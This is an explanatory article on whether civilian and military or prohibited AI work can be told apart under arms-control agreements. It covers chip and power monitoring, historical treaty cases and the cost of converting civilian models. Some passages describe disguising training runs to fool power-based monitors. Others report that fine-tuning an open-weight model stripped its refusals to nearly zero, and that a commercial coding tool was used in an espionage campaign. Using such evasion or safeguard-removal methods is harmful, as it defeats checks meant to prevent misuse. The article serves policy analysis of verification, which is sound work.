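# Dual-Use Ambiguity in AI: Telling Civilian from Prohibited Work

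## What dual use means for chips, models and AI research

A technology is dual use when it has both permitted civilian or scientific applications and military or prohibited ones. A lorry, for example, can deliver food or carry troops. Artificial intelligence (AI) is more broadly dual use, because the same chips, software and research methods are used for chatbots, weather forecasts, drug discovery, intelligence analysis and weapons. For this reason, CNAS's *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), a historical study from a Washington think tank, compares AI to electricity or the internal combustion engine.

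This breadth complicates any international agreement that would forbid some AI work and allow the rest. Someone has to tell the two apart, often from outside the building and sometimes against the wishes of the state that controls it. Distinguishability is the usual term for how easily an outsider can do this.

### How an AI system comes about

A modern AI system is centred on a model, which consists mostly of numbers called weights. The weights set how strongly each part of a large network of simple calculations influences the next. Developers set the weights by training the model rather than by writing them by hand. They repeatedly give the model examples, measure its errors and adjust the weights to reduce them.

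Pre-training, the first stage of training, has traditionally used most of the computation. In this stage, the model learns from a very large and varied collection of text, images or other data. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific review for policymakers, pre-training takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. These chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), sit in data centres that supply power and cooling. The usual measure of a training run is the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, it uses.

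The next step is fine-tuning, which means training the finished model further, with far less data and computation, to change what it does. For example, a developer might fine-tune a general model on a large set of medical scans. The developer then adds filters, a chat window or access to the web, and people start to use the product. Inference, or running a trained model, normally leaves the weights unchanged.

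Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, but the *International AI Safety Report* cites a reported cost of about $10,000 for fine-tuning one DeepSeek model on the outputs of another. A model's weights are a file, and anyone who has that file can run and modify the model without paying to develop it again.

### What an agreement might forbid

Proposals differ in what they would restrict. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, consider three aims: knowing where AI chips are, ensuring that no training run exceeds an agreed amount of computation, and ensuring that a state testing another's model is testing the real one. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, add halts on models whose risks nobody can manage, compulsory safety tests, and limits on large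 models specialised for military purposes. They suggest setting the military limits by restricting training data, such as weapons data, but concede that small-scale AI may often suffice for a narrow military application. Their verification methods apply to thousands of chips running for months, but a model that steers a drone may need far fewer.

CNAS judges that a ban on all military AI is probably unachievable. It would also cover many military uses that few people worry about, such as predicting when equipment will fail and processing routine data.

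These proposals follow a similar procedure whatever the rule. Each state makes a declaration, a formal statement to its treaty partners of what it has and does. Inspectors then check that the declared work matches its description and complies with the rule. They also look for undeclared chips and undeclared uses of chips.

### One data centre, four tenants

Suppose a data centre with 20,000 AI chips has four tenants. A drug company trains a model on molecular structures and toxicity measurements, then uses it to screen candidate medicines. A chatbot firm fine-tunes a language model and serves it to customers. The national weather service runs forecasts, some with AI and some with conventional physics simulations. The defence ministry rents the remaining racks and declares that it uses them to predict equipment failures. The agreement in force permits all of this and forbids the use of AI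 to develop weapons.

A data center's location is little help in telling civilian from prohibited work. Wilkins (2026), in *US Army Declares Plan to Build Private AI Data Centers*, reported that the US Army was offering land at nine bases to commercial developers, so a civilian chatbot may soon run on a military base.

Four things can be unclear about such a building, and arguments about dual use often switch between them. The simplest is what an object is. An inspector can open a rack and confirm that it holds AI chips, but all four tenants may rent the same type of chip, and these chips also run non-AI work, such as the weather service's simulations. Weapons pose the same difficulty. CNAS observes that a "smart" missile may look just like a "dumb" one because the difference is in the software.

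The same chip can train a model, run one, simulate the atmosphere or sit idle, so identifying the chip does not show what it is being used for. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cables of a single high-end GPU and recorded five-second stretches of activity across seventeen AI models and twenty-five kinds of non-AI work. Their classifier separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on models absent from its training data. The most useful signal was the weight update in each training step, which does not occur during inference. Detection was less reliable when they disguised training by mixing small weight updates into ordinary inference. A detector trained without examples of this disguise caught between 48% and 88% of cases, depending on the model, and at least 98%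 once they added a rule aimed at the weight update.

Suppose the probe detects training in both the drug company's racks and the ministry's. Both readings are correct, but the inspector still does not know what either model is for. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) argues that civilian and military AI are identical technologies in different settings, unlike uranium, where reactor fuel and weapons material differ in enrichment. That is right about chips and largely right about training methods, but it goes too far for finished systems. A model fine-tuned on weapons data differs from one fine-tuned on customer complaints, and an inspector who could read the data would see the difference. The inspector may not have that access, though, and some data, such as toxicity measurements, can be used to develop both medicines and poisons.

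A civilian system could also be put to a prohibited use later. The drug company's model may be exactly what the company declares and still help someone design a poison after a little fine-tuning or once someone else has it. CNAS warns that where software makes the difference between permitted and banned use, a state can update the software once the inspectors have left. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) similarly warns that even if every known military site follows the rules, a state could run forbidden military work on nominally civilian chips.

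### Three ways to write the prohibition

A treaty can forbid an object, an activity or a purpose, and the choice determines what an inspector has to observe.

A rule about objects forbids having a thing, or having more than a stated amount of it. Baker and colleagues point out that if states cap the number of AI chips each may own, inspectors only have to check the declared chips and search for hidden ones, whatever the chips are used for. Scher and Thiergart think inspectors could start on this immediately by visiting data centres, counting chips and installing cameras. Cold War treaties set a precedent by limiting or banning whole classes of missiles, whatever warhead they carried, because other states could observe the missile more easily than its payload. Because a cap on chips applies regardless of use, it also takes capacity from harmless users such as weather services.

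A rule about activities forbids doing something, for instance training any model with more than 10^25 FLOP. Now the inspector must account for how the chips spend their time. Scher and Thiergart describe the reasoning: confirm how much chip time the declared work consumed, subtract it from the total, and see whether enough is left over for a violation. With invented figures, 20,000 chips provide 14.4 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If inspectors can confirm 13.9 million, half a million remain unexplained. At 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second on each chip, that remainder comes to

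500,000 × 3,600 × 4 × 10^14 ≈ 7 × 10^23 FLOP,

or about 7% of the limit. One month's gap is too small for a prohibited run. Fourteen such months would be enough, and so would fourteen such buildings in one month if their operator could make them train together. Nobody has to ask the ministry or the chatbot firm why it is training a model.

A rule about purpose forbids work towards a stated end, such as developing weapons. The chemical weapons treaty has such a rule, the general purpose criterion, under which a toxic chemical is a weapon unless its holder has it for a permitted purpose. A purpose rule addresses the use people fear without restricting a drug company's legitimate work. It may also stay effective for longer. CNAS concludes from the historical record that early bans on new weapons are more likely to succeed when they address intent, as the ban on lasers meant to blind permanently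 does, than when they specify technical details that soon change. But inspectors then need evidence of people's plans, such as contracts, staff, what a ministry asks its model and how it uses the answers.

### What an inspector could see in each layer

| Layer | What looks the same for all four tenants | What can differ |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Type of chip, racks, cooling | Connections between chips: large training runs need faster links than a chatbot service |
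| Power | The rhythm of large-scale training, whoever is training | Training against most inference |
| Code | Standard software for training and running models | Physics simulation; links to weapons hardware |
| Data | File formats, and some contents with several uses | Weather records, chat logs, maintenance logs, weapons data |
| Weights | Large files of numbers | How the model behaves under test |
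| Outputs | Text, numbers and images | Forecasts, candidate medicines, failure predictions, weapon designs |

An inspector can examine chips and power use without reading anyone's files. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) asked what a single meter on a building's power supply could reveal. When thousands of chips train one model together, they alternate between computing and exchanging results about once a second, so the building's power draw rises and falls at the same rate. In simulated data, their method detected at least 96% of the training runs that an operator made no effort to hide. But they note that large batches of inference and ordinary repeating calculations can produce a similar pattern. An inspector might therefore mistake the drug company's overnight screening of a million compounds for AI training.

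An inspector can begin to tell what tenants' work is for from their code, data and outputs, but these are also the tenants' most valuable secrets. Baker and colleagues propose running the inspector's tests on secured computers that release very little, at the minimum a pass or a fail. For data, *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* describes secure devices on ordinary chips, designed to recognise certain risky biological data and block training on them, so that such training could happen only in controlled facilities. That would stop the chatbot firm, which has no obvious need for such data, but the drug company might have a good reason to train on them.

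A model's weights hold what it has learned, but nobody can yet read them reliably. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that nuclear inspection relies on physical measurements that trained experts can check independently. Methods for reading a model's internals are not yet mature enough to produce evidence that all experts would accept. An inspector can question the model instead, but the answers are evidence only about that version of the model and those questions.

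### False alarms and missed violations

All of these checks can go wrong in two ways. In a false alarm, the inspector judges permitted work to be prohibited, for example by accusing the weather service of hidden training. In a missed violation, the inspector fails to recognize prohibited work.

Reducing false alarms tends to increase missed violations, and vice versa, because the evidence usually gives only a degree of suspicion, like a score, and the scores of innocent and prohibited work overlap. Somebody has to choose the score at which work is flagged. A lower threshold catches more violations but also flags more innocent work.

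*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tests, on a single GPU, a monitor that learns the electrical pattern of declared work and flags anything else. With a complete record of the declared work, the monitor caught all 188 scored episodes of hidden training and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. In an extreme case, Kimpson built the monitor from only one kind of declared work, leaving out idle time among other things, and it was in alarm for 99.97% of the time the chip was idle. Raising the threshold to accommodate idling stopped the false alarms, but the monitor then missed all 188 episodes.

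The trade-off between the two error rates is strict only while the evidence stays the same. Kimpson kept both low by using a fuller record of permitted work. Such a record would be hard to maintain in a shared data centre, because four tenants keep changing their software and the record may not cover new kinds of jobs.

Small error rates also add up. The building-level meter that Kimpson and colleagues simulated has a 1% false-alarm rate for each five-minute window. A day has 288 windows, so an innocent building would set off about three false alarms a day, and a thousand such buildings nearly 3,000. The researchers therefore combine the windows into one judgment about the whole run, which has a false-alarm rate near 0.1% over a day. An operator using the best disguise they found still escaped detection under that test in 13% of runs after a day. In small-scale training, however, the disguise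 required 93% more computation to reach the same result.

Judging purpose involves the same trade-off, but inspectors have no instrument to calibrate. If they suspect every tenant that holds toxicity data, they will catch a weapons programme posing as a drug company but also accuse real drug companies, and if they clear every tenant with a commercial contract, they will miss the weapons programme. For ambiguous findings, Baker and colleagues propose that inspectors first request clarification, then carry out a focused investigation and more intrusive checks. In extreme cases, inspectors could demand that the state switch off some or all of its AI computing while they investigate, which would also interrupt weather forecasting if the shutdown covered the whole shared data centre.

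## Why some dual-use technologies can be controlled and others cannot

Inspectors make fewer mistakes of both kinds when they see more, but the state being inspected then reveals more of its secrets. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), a paper on the race to build superhuman AI, describes the ideal check as one that reveals whether a state is complying with a treaty and nothing else. Real inspections reveal more than that. Someone who visits a naval base to count submarines also sees the base's defences.

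Almost every weapon is related to some civilian technology, but this problem causes only some arms control talks to fail. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) explains the difference by two properties of the technology. Distinguishability is how easily inspectors can tell its military uses from its civilian ones, and integration is how widely the armed forces and the economy use it. When distinguishability is low, inspectors have to see more to tell whether a state is cheating, and when integration is high, whatever they see reveals more about matters outside the treaty.

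### How much inspectors must see, and what it costs to show them

Four attributes determine how easily other states can tell the military version of a technology from the civilian one. The first is its physical properties. A warship differs from a freighter in size, shape and material, while a microbe is too small to see. The second is how engineers develop it. If the same machines and techniques produce both versions, it is hard to tell from a factory which one it makes. The third is how the technology is used, since armed forces may station and operate their version differently, for example by putting rockets in underground silos. The fourth is how quickly a civilian item can be converted into a military one, because a slower conversion gives other states more time to notice. A technology can be easy to distinguish by one attribute and hard by another, so the final rating of high or low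 is a judgement about which attributes matter most.

Integration has two attributes: how many tasks people use the technology for, and how little each additional unit costs, since cheaper technologies spread more widely. Vaynman and Volpe show how inspecting an integrated technology can reveal unrelated secrets. They imagine a treaty banning armed drones, under which inspectors visit a civilian factory to check that it makes none. Even if the factory complies, the inspectors learn how many military drones of other kinds the country could build, and which buildings to bomb in a war. They may also learn the design of a power system that a foreign competitor would like to copy. An inspector at a nuclear power station learns far less about the country's military.

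Combining the two properties gives four cells.

| | Low integration | High integration |
|---|---|---|
| High distinguishability | Few obstacles. 2 episodes: long-range rockets from 1970, spacecraft until 1970 | Inspections reveal too much, but states need few of them. 16 episodes, including warships, aircraft and artillery |
| Low distinguishability | Inspections must be intrusive, but states can tolerate them. 6 episodes, including nuclear and chemical technology | The "dead zone". 5 episodes: cyber weapons, recent drones, motor vehicles, biotechnology from 1953, spacecraft from 1970 |

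The dead zone is where inspectors need to see a great deal but the state can safely show very little, so there may be no level of access that both sides would accept. Either problem alone is manageable. Plants that make reactor fuel can also make material for bombs, so nuclear inspectors need close access, but states granted it because it revealed little about their other forces. For warships the problem was secrecy, but the naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 limited battleships without inspections, because heavy guns and armour set them apart and intelligence services could watch the shipyards.

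### How the cases fell

To test the theory, Vaynman and Volpe listed 24 technologies that states have used as weapons or weapon platforms, and checked the list against every arms control agreement from 1816 to 2010. Five of the technologies (rockets, spacecraft, biotechnology, drones and firearms) moved from one of the theory's categories to another as they developed, so they are counted twice, for a total of 29 episodes.

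In the dead zone of indistinguishable, widespread technologies, the only agreement was the ban on biological weapons, which still has no standing inspection system. Both episodes involving distinguishable niche technologies produced agreements. For distinguishable but widespread technologies, states relied on intelligence alone in eight instances and restricted where, when or how closely inspectors could look in seven. For indistinguishable niche technologies, states reached agreements on nuclear, chemical and early biological weapons, but talks on early rockets failed, and other factors made arms control unattractive anyway for hypersonic vehicles and early firearms.

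This pattern fits the theory, but the dead zone rests on only five episodes, and the people who proposed the theory also rated the technologies, though they used a published codebook. The successful limits on airships, railcars and torpedoes are also weak evidence, because victors imposed them on states they had just defeated. Better evidence comes from technologies whose rating changed while the same two governments kept negotiating.

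### Long-range rockets and anti-satellite weapons

In 1964 the United States proposed to the Soviet Union that both countries freeze their ballistic missiles. American intelligence had already identified the main Soviet launch sites, but the Soviet space programme used the same boosters and launch facilities as the military. The Americans therefore wanted inspectors at both missile and space sites. The Soviets refused, and the talks failed.

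Over the next few years, the two kinds of rocket became less alike. The armed forces moved their missiles into hardened silos, where they were more likely to survive an attack. The space programmes built larger, liquid-fuelled launchers for heavier loads and kept using well-known sites above ground. By 1971 American intelligence could easily tell the two apart. The United States stopped asking for inspections in the talks that led to the SALT agreements, which limited long-range missiles in the 1970s.

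Vaynman and Volpe point out that in 1962 the Americans knew where the launch sites were but had trouble telling what the rockets were for, and that the 1971 intelligence estimate itself cited physical differences between the rockets. Both facts weigh against the obvious rival explanation, that spy satellites had improved. Nuclear parity gave both sides a motive to negotiate but would not by itself have made inspections unnecessary.

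Spacecraft became harder to control as the technology developed. In the 1960s American intelligence was confident that it could tell a scientific satellite from a nuclear weapon in orbit, and the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which bans putting nuclear weapons in orbit, has no provisions for verifying that ban. Engineers later built spacecraft that could manoeuvre close to others and dock with them. A craft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it. Satellites were also becoming part of ordinary military operations, shipping and surveying, so inspecting them would reveal more about those activities.

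The superpowers negotiated over anti-satellite weapons three times between 1978 and 1989 without success. The Soviets wanted the American Space Shuttle on the list of banned systems. The Americans insisted that it was civilian but struggled to find a way for the Soviets to confirm this. They also suspected that Soviet satellites carried hidden weapons. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that nobody could verify a comprehensive ban, because some systems built for other missions could also attack satellites. It also said that inspections risked revealing too much.

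Bad relations do not explain this failure well. The same two states signed the second SALT agreement in June 1979 and agreed in 1987 to eliminate intermediate-range missiles under intrusive inspection, but their anti-satellite talks produced no agreement. The governments and the period were roughly the same in these cases, although the comparison does not account for how much each side wanted to keep each weapon.

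### Whether AI belongs in the dead zone

Vaynman and Volpe end their article by calling the obstacles to controlling AI insurmountable. *The Manhattan Trap* applies their framework and likewise concludes that arms control for AI in general is unlikely to succeed. The argument is that military AI will look like civilian AI, any difference will be visible only inside the system, and AI will be used throughout both the armed forces and the economy, so states will refuse to let inspectors look inside.

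The premise about integration is the hardest to dispute. In the data centre with four tenants, an inspector who examined the defence ministry's work too freely could also learn about the drug company's research. But none of the 29 episodes involves a technology like AI. Vaynman and Volpe say in their online appendix that they left out anything that cannot itself be a weapon or carry one, which excludes components, logistics, means of production and technologies that improve other equipment. They quickly rated twelve of these excluded technologies, and gave all twelve high integration and ten low distinguishability. The ten included semiconductors, electricity and high-performance computers.

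The technologies most similar to AI would therefore fall in the dead zone, and no treaty limits them. Vaynman and Volpe still had good reason to exclude them. States never seriously considered limiting electricity or semiconductors because they had little to gain from it, so counting these as failures of arms control would have overstated how much the technology itself determines the outcome. The same caution applies to AI, because the historical record does not show what happens when rival states badly want to limit a technology of this kind. Baker and colleagues think fear of catastrophe could make states want to limit AI, and cite the cooperation that followed the Cuban missile crisis.

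Military and civilian AI also look more alike in some respects than in others. *The GPT Dilemma* (Hickey, OpenAI, 2024) extended the theory by rating distinguishability separately for a model's inputs, its capabilities, the systems people build around it and how they deploy those systems.

Among the inputs, Hickey rates algorithms very low, data low and computing power low to medium. Fine-tuning data are better evidence of a developer's aims than pre-training data, because the developer chooses them for a particular task. Capabilities become harder to classify as civilian or military as models grow more general, since skills such as long-term planning are useful to both companies and militaries.

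Systems are easier to tell apart. Hickey rates software medium and hardware high on this measure, because people can usually tell what a weapon built for one job is meant to do. The American Aegis system, for example, can defend against short- and medium-range missiles but would do poorly against longer-range ones. Hickey says this is why Vladimir Putin could support its deployment in the Black Sea in 2009, since it threatened Iran's missiles more than Russia's. A general model might learn to track missiles of any range, which would weaken that kind of reassurance, although the interceptors would still need new hardware.

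At deployment, much depends on how far civilian progress carries over to military use. Hickey measures this by dividing the percentage gain in military capability by the percentage gain in civilian capability that caused it. A ratio close to 1 means low distinguishability. If a hypothetical 10% civilian gain brings a 2% military gain, the ratio is 0.2. Hickey thought the ratio was low in 2024 because models were too unreliable for many military settings. It has probably risen since. *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026) describes how a Chinese state-sponsored group used Anthropic's commercial coding tool to carry out 80 to 90% of an espionage campaign against about thirty targets.

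Hickey concludes that limits on weapon platforms are more workable than limits on AI models. His precedent is the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which banned ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Platform limits would still leave the AI inside the weapons largely unchecked, because the operator can change the software after an inspection.

### Making military AI look military

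The history of rockets suggests another approach, making the technology more distinguishable. Vaynman and Volpe discuss it in their chapter of Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*. They still place AI in the dead zone and think attempts to control AI itself will fail, but they also worry that AI will put other weapons there too. A warship that needs no crew, for instance, could look like a cargo vessel. They want governments to keep AI-enabled weapons recognisable, so that limits on those weapons remain possible.

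A small group of leading states and companies with common standards, an "AI cartel," would do the work. Military systems might carry a cryptographic watermark, run on separate chips, be developed at sites with no connection to civilian networks, or keep records of their reasoning that an auditor can follow. Members would audit one another and supply advanced military AI only to states that adopted the same rules. Companies would join for commercial reasons. Similarly, American chemical firms backed the chemical weapons treaty partly because exclusion from regulated markets could have cost them $600 million a year.

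It is less clear why a cheater would watermark its military models. A state that wants to pass one off as civilian can leave the watermark out, and inspectors would expect a civilian model to have none. The requirement becomes useful once inspectors gain access to a weapon and find an unmarked model inside, because that would be a violation whatever the owner said about the model.

Vaynman and Volpe acknowledge the incentive to cheat but think a cartel could survive it under certain conditions. Nobody must be able to keep a secret lead for long, and the lead must not be worth too much while it lasts. In particular, the first state to build AI that matches people at most valuable work must not gain the power to eliminate its rivals. Disguising previously recognisable weapons must bring no large or lasting advantage, and the rules must not expose companies' secrets. These assumptions are demanding,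 and the first two are among the main things rival governments disagree about.

The rocket precedent is also weaker than it looks, because the superpowers put their missiles in silos to protect them, not to help each other's inspectors. Disguising the missiles as space launchers would have meant giving up that protection. A watermark gives its owner no comparable benefit, so the owner loses nothing by omitting it. Separate hardware and isolated networks are more promising because armed forces may want them anyway, to keep out spies. Hickey notes that battlefield equipment often needs durability and security more than speed, and that a drone cannot always wait for an answer from a distant data centre. Military planning and weapons research have no such needs and could keep using the same systems as civilian research.

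### The dispute over large-scale computing

*The Tragedy of Productivity* calls civilian and military AI completely inseparable. It compares AI with nuclear, chemical and biological weapons on eight dimensions and rates AI the hardest to control on all of them. Counting eight dimensions exaggerates the case, because three of them (strategic value, dual use, and the convergence of economic and military aims) overlap heavily. The verification rating also treats AI as unobservable software and leaves out the chips, buildings and electricity it needs. As evidence, the paper cites the war in Ukraine, where both sides went from dozens of drones a month to thousands within two years despite earlier international talks on weapons. This shows how hard restraint is during a war, but it does not test a peacetime agreement with inspections.

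Dodge and Hochberg worry more about who would cheat. They expect China to sign an agreement and break it, while American courts and institutions would make the United States comply. They also argue that China is behind in leading models and chips and would gain from slowing everyone else down. They think inspection would not help because the same model can draft a legal brief and then a phishing campaign with no change that an inspector could measure. They would rather deny China chips, manufacturing tools and cloud access.

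Expecting a rival to cheat is a reason to insist on inspections, and it rules out an agreement only if inspections cannot work. Dodge and Hochberg's position on whether they can work is awkward, because they say that chips are concentrated and visible enough to withhold, yet deny that chip-hours can be inspected or limited. They do show that chips leak. Singapore charged three men in 2025 over servers with restricted chips, and at least eleven Chinese entities sought access to such chips through cloud services. Such leaks would weaken a treaty, but they also weaken the export controls that Dodge and Hochberg prefer.

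Vaynman and Volpe describe how Allied inspectors in Germany after the First World War failed to distinguish machinery for general use from machinery for weapons, because many factories could make both. Dodge and Hochberg stress that the Allies knew about German violations but lacked the will to respond, a separate problem that better inspections would not have solved.

Others avoid drawing a line between civilian and military work. Scher and Thiergart would ideally ban dangerous AI directly, but they consider this intractable for now because people understand the dangers too poorly. As a substitute, they propose limiting the size of training runs, and they would first exclude computers too weak to contribute to such a run. The largest runs take thousands of chips, so in the terms of the 2023 theory, the limit moves the controlled activity out of the dead zone and closer to warships, which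 are easy enough to recognise but surrounded by secrets. Like a cap on chips, though, the limit also applies to civilian developers, and it misses work that needs few chips.

Inspections could still expose secrets, so Baker and colleagues try to reduce what inspectors have to see. They describe six largely independent ways to check large-scale computing: security features inside chips, devices that tap the traffic between chips, sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. If the technical checks can show whether a state is complying without revealing the underlying data, high integration is less of a problem, and the premise that states must refuse inspection is much weaker. Baker and colleagues found a plausible answer to every obstacle they identified, but they warn that states could probably circumvent the technical methods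 until much more research is done. Whistleblowing and interviews could start sooner, but their success depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are.

Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, agrees that a large training run is visible enough to monitor but doubts that inspectors can easily separate evidence of compliance from secrets. Records of chip use could show how fast a state can mobilise its computing power and which buildings do national security work. Even summaries might reveal the timing of a laboratory's experiments, and a rival could store these summaries to analyse later with better AI. Daley wants the inspected state to be able to confirm what inspectors collected, kept and passed on. Researchers have reduced such leaks in six limited tasks, but nobody has shown that this would work against a hostile state across a whole treaty.

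If a state responds to these fears by restricting access, its rival has more reason for doubt and asks for more access. Daley therefore considers a modest agreement in which the United States and China would declare training runs above a set size and accept monitoring of them, but not cap them. Even this agreement is plausible only if neither side expects a small lead to become a lasting monopoly. Vaynman and Volpe set a similar condition for their cartel. The size of a training run will also become a poorer guide to danger as training grows more efficient and models gain abilities from extra computation when they are used.

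Technical measurements alone cannot determine how much doubt a government should accept. In early 1963, seismographs could not always distinguish an underground nuclear test from an earthquake. The Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year, and the United States wanted seven. They never agreed on a full ban, and the treaty they signed that year left out underground tests, the only kind that needed inspectors. Daley expects the same kind of bargaining over how large a hidden training run would have to be detected under an AI agreement, and how quickly.

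## What it costs to turn a civilian model into a military one

A treaty partner can detect a hidden training run only if the run is large enough, and a state that already has a capable civilian model may not need a large run. It can adapt the model with a small fraction of the computation that the original developer used. The other resources it needs depend on the military use.

Conversion cost is the money, time, data and skill needed to turn a civilian capability into a military or prohibited one. A high cost usually slows conversion, which makes it easier for other states to notice in time.

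To turn a civilian model into a military one, a developer needs computing power and specialised data for further training, and people who understand both AI and the military task. Someone may have to remove the safeguards (refusals and filters) that companies add to prevent misuse. The model may also have to work with sensors, weapons or military networks, and the armed forces will want to test it before they rely on it. Hickey includes compatibility with existing defence systems in the cost of conversion, and points out that conversion can happen unintentionally. A state can therefore come closer to a military capability without deciding to build one.

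The computation needed to convert a civilian model is usually cheap, and so is removing its safeguards for anyone who holds the weights. Data and skilled people cost more for some tasks than for others. Integration and testing can be slow and expensive for a weapon but trivial for a system that only writes reports.

### A small fraction of the original computation

Suppose a company pre-trained a language model with 4 × 10^24 FLOP, and a defence ministry fine-tunes it with 10^21. The ministry's share of the original computation is

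10^21 ÷ (4 × 10^24) = 0.00025, or 0.025%.

On chips that each perform 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, like those in the data centre with four tenants, the original training takes about 2.8 million chip-hours and the fine-tuning takes about 700. Eight chips can finish the fine-tuning in under four days. At an assumed rent of $3 per chip-hour, the original training cost the company about $8.3 million, and the fine-tuning costs the ministry about $2,100.

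Inspectors in that data centre could not explain half a million chip-hours a month, which is enough to hide about 700 fine-tuning runs of this size. Counting the original training towards a limit of 10^25 FLOP would not help either, because the total would still be well below it, at 4.001 × 10^24 FLOP.

A more ambitious fine-tuning run costing a million dollars would use about 330,000 chip-hours at the same rent, or 12% of the original training. Even this would fit within the unexplained half million chip-hours. A cap on large training runs can limit which new models a state develops, but it has almost no effect on what the state does with the models it already has.

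### Removing the safeguards

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) tested what an attacker could do with an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, its researchers trained a near-final version to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. They assumed an attacker with technical expertise, specialised data and a seven-figure dollar budget for computation, but without the means to build such a model from scratch.

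Removing the model's safeguards was easy, but adding new abilities was harder. Its refusal rate for unsafe requests fell to nearly 0%, and it could keep its scores on general tests. In biology, the adapted model scored one point higher than o3, an earlier OpenAI model, on one of the company's tests and lower on the rest. It also remained worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols. Much of its improvement came from no longer refusing requests and from having access to a web browser.

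The extra training made no clear difference to the model's hacking ability. The model did slightly better on professional-level puzzles, but within the margin of error. In five simulated computer networks, it never completed an attack without hints. Most failures came from using time and tools poorly or abandoning a promising approach too soon, and had little to do with knowledge of hacking.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's safety advisory group concluded that the adapted versions did not reach "High" capability in either field. In biology, "High" means giving novices meaningful help in creating known threats.

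OpenAI was deciding whether to release the model, so it had an interest in a reassuring answer. But it also used better training tools than most attackers have. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their data sets were fairly small and their supporting software simple, so a determined state might have achieved more.

The study is better evidence about the cost of conversion than about the danger of current models. Fine-tuning mostly gave the attacker access to abilities the model already had. If the same is true of stronger models, military users will get most of the benefit of each civilian improvement for little extra money. Wallace and colleagues warn that even small open-weight models may reach the High threshold if progress continues. The hacking result already seems out of date given the espionage campaign that Dodge and Hochberg describe.

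### One model, two sets of customers

Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models are the limiting case, because turning one into the other requires no training. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the company launched both in June on the same underlying model. The public could use Fable, but a weaker model answered queries on some risky topics. Only a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers could use Mythos, which had the safeguards lifted in some areas.

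The arrangement continued in later versions. R&D World reported that Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical weights. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) again described one model with two levels of access. Organisations working on cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos. Both Fable and Mythos cost $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens (a token is a word or part of a word).

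Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that Fable scored 74.6% and Mythos 75.3% on one test of scientific research. The company attributes the difference to tasks in which Fable's safeguards intervened, so a customer might not notice which version was running on most work.

Neither version is a weapon, and the customers for Mythos are supposed to be defenders and medical researchers, but the pair shows how little an inspector might learn from a model's weights. If a state gave the public a model with safeguards and gave its weapons laboratories the same model without them, the weight files would match. The inspector would have to examine the filters, the user list and the query logs. Anthropic keeps Mythos data for 30 days by default for safety monitoring, so such logs can exist, but a state that runs its own model can delete them.

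How hard the conversion is also depends on who is doing it. Anthropic can change a customer's access without retraining the model. A customer who wants the restricted abilities has to pass the company's vetting or evade its filters, and someone who stole the weights could run the model without the filters.

The company can also change what separates the two versions. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reported that in August Anthropic cut the number of biology blocks by about 85% because they were stopping too much harmless work. It kept the blocks on virology and toxicology. A treaty that defined a civilian model by its safeguards would have to account for changes like this, which a company can make without changing the weights.

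### Specialised data and the people who can use it

A general model may lack the knowledge a military task requires. Armed forces can fine-tune a civilian model on their own manuals, reports and recordings.

Chinese researchers did something similar with Llama, Meta's family of open-weight models. SiliconANGLE's *Chinese researchers used Llama 13B to build chatbot optimized for military use* (2024) describes a paper by six researchers at three institutions, two of which are under the Chinese military's Academy of Military Science. They built the tool, ChatBIT, on Llama 2 13B, a model with 13 billion weights, according to the original Reuters report, carried by the Ghanaian Times as *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use*. The researchers described potential military applications, which is weaker evidence than a tool in service.

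Meta's licence prohibited military use, but the researchers already had the weights, so the ban added nothing to their conversion cost. RSIS (2025), a Singapore research institute, notes that the US Department of Defense has explored similar applications with American companies, and that Meta changed its policy in November 2024 to allow use by US government agencies.

A developer can also get training data through distillation, which means training a smaller model on a stronger model's answers. Baptista (2026), in *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems*, reported that Chinese researchers had done this with models from OpenAI and Anthropic. The evidence came from more than 80 Chinese papers and patents, according to ChinaTechNews' *Chinese military used OpenAI, Anthropic AI outputs to train their defence systems* (2026). The resulting models are specialised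 and small enough to run locally, without the computing resources needed to build a leading system.

Distillation replaces some of the skilled people as well as some of the data, because the stronger model supplies expertise that the developer would otherwise have to hire. Some experts are still needed, and Wallace and colleagues note that assembling some of their biology data probably took more expertise than a novice would have. A national weapons laboratory already employs such experts, so the need for expertise is mainly a barrier to individuals and small groups.

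### Models that never learned the dangerous material

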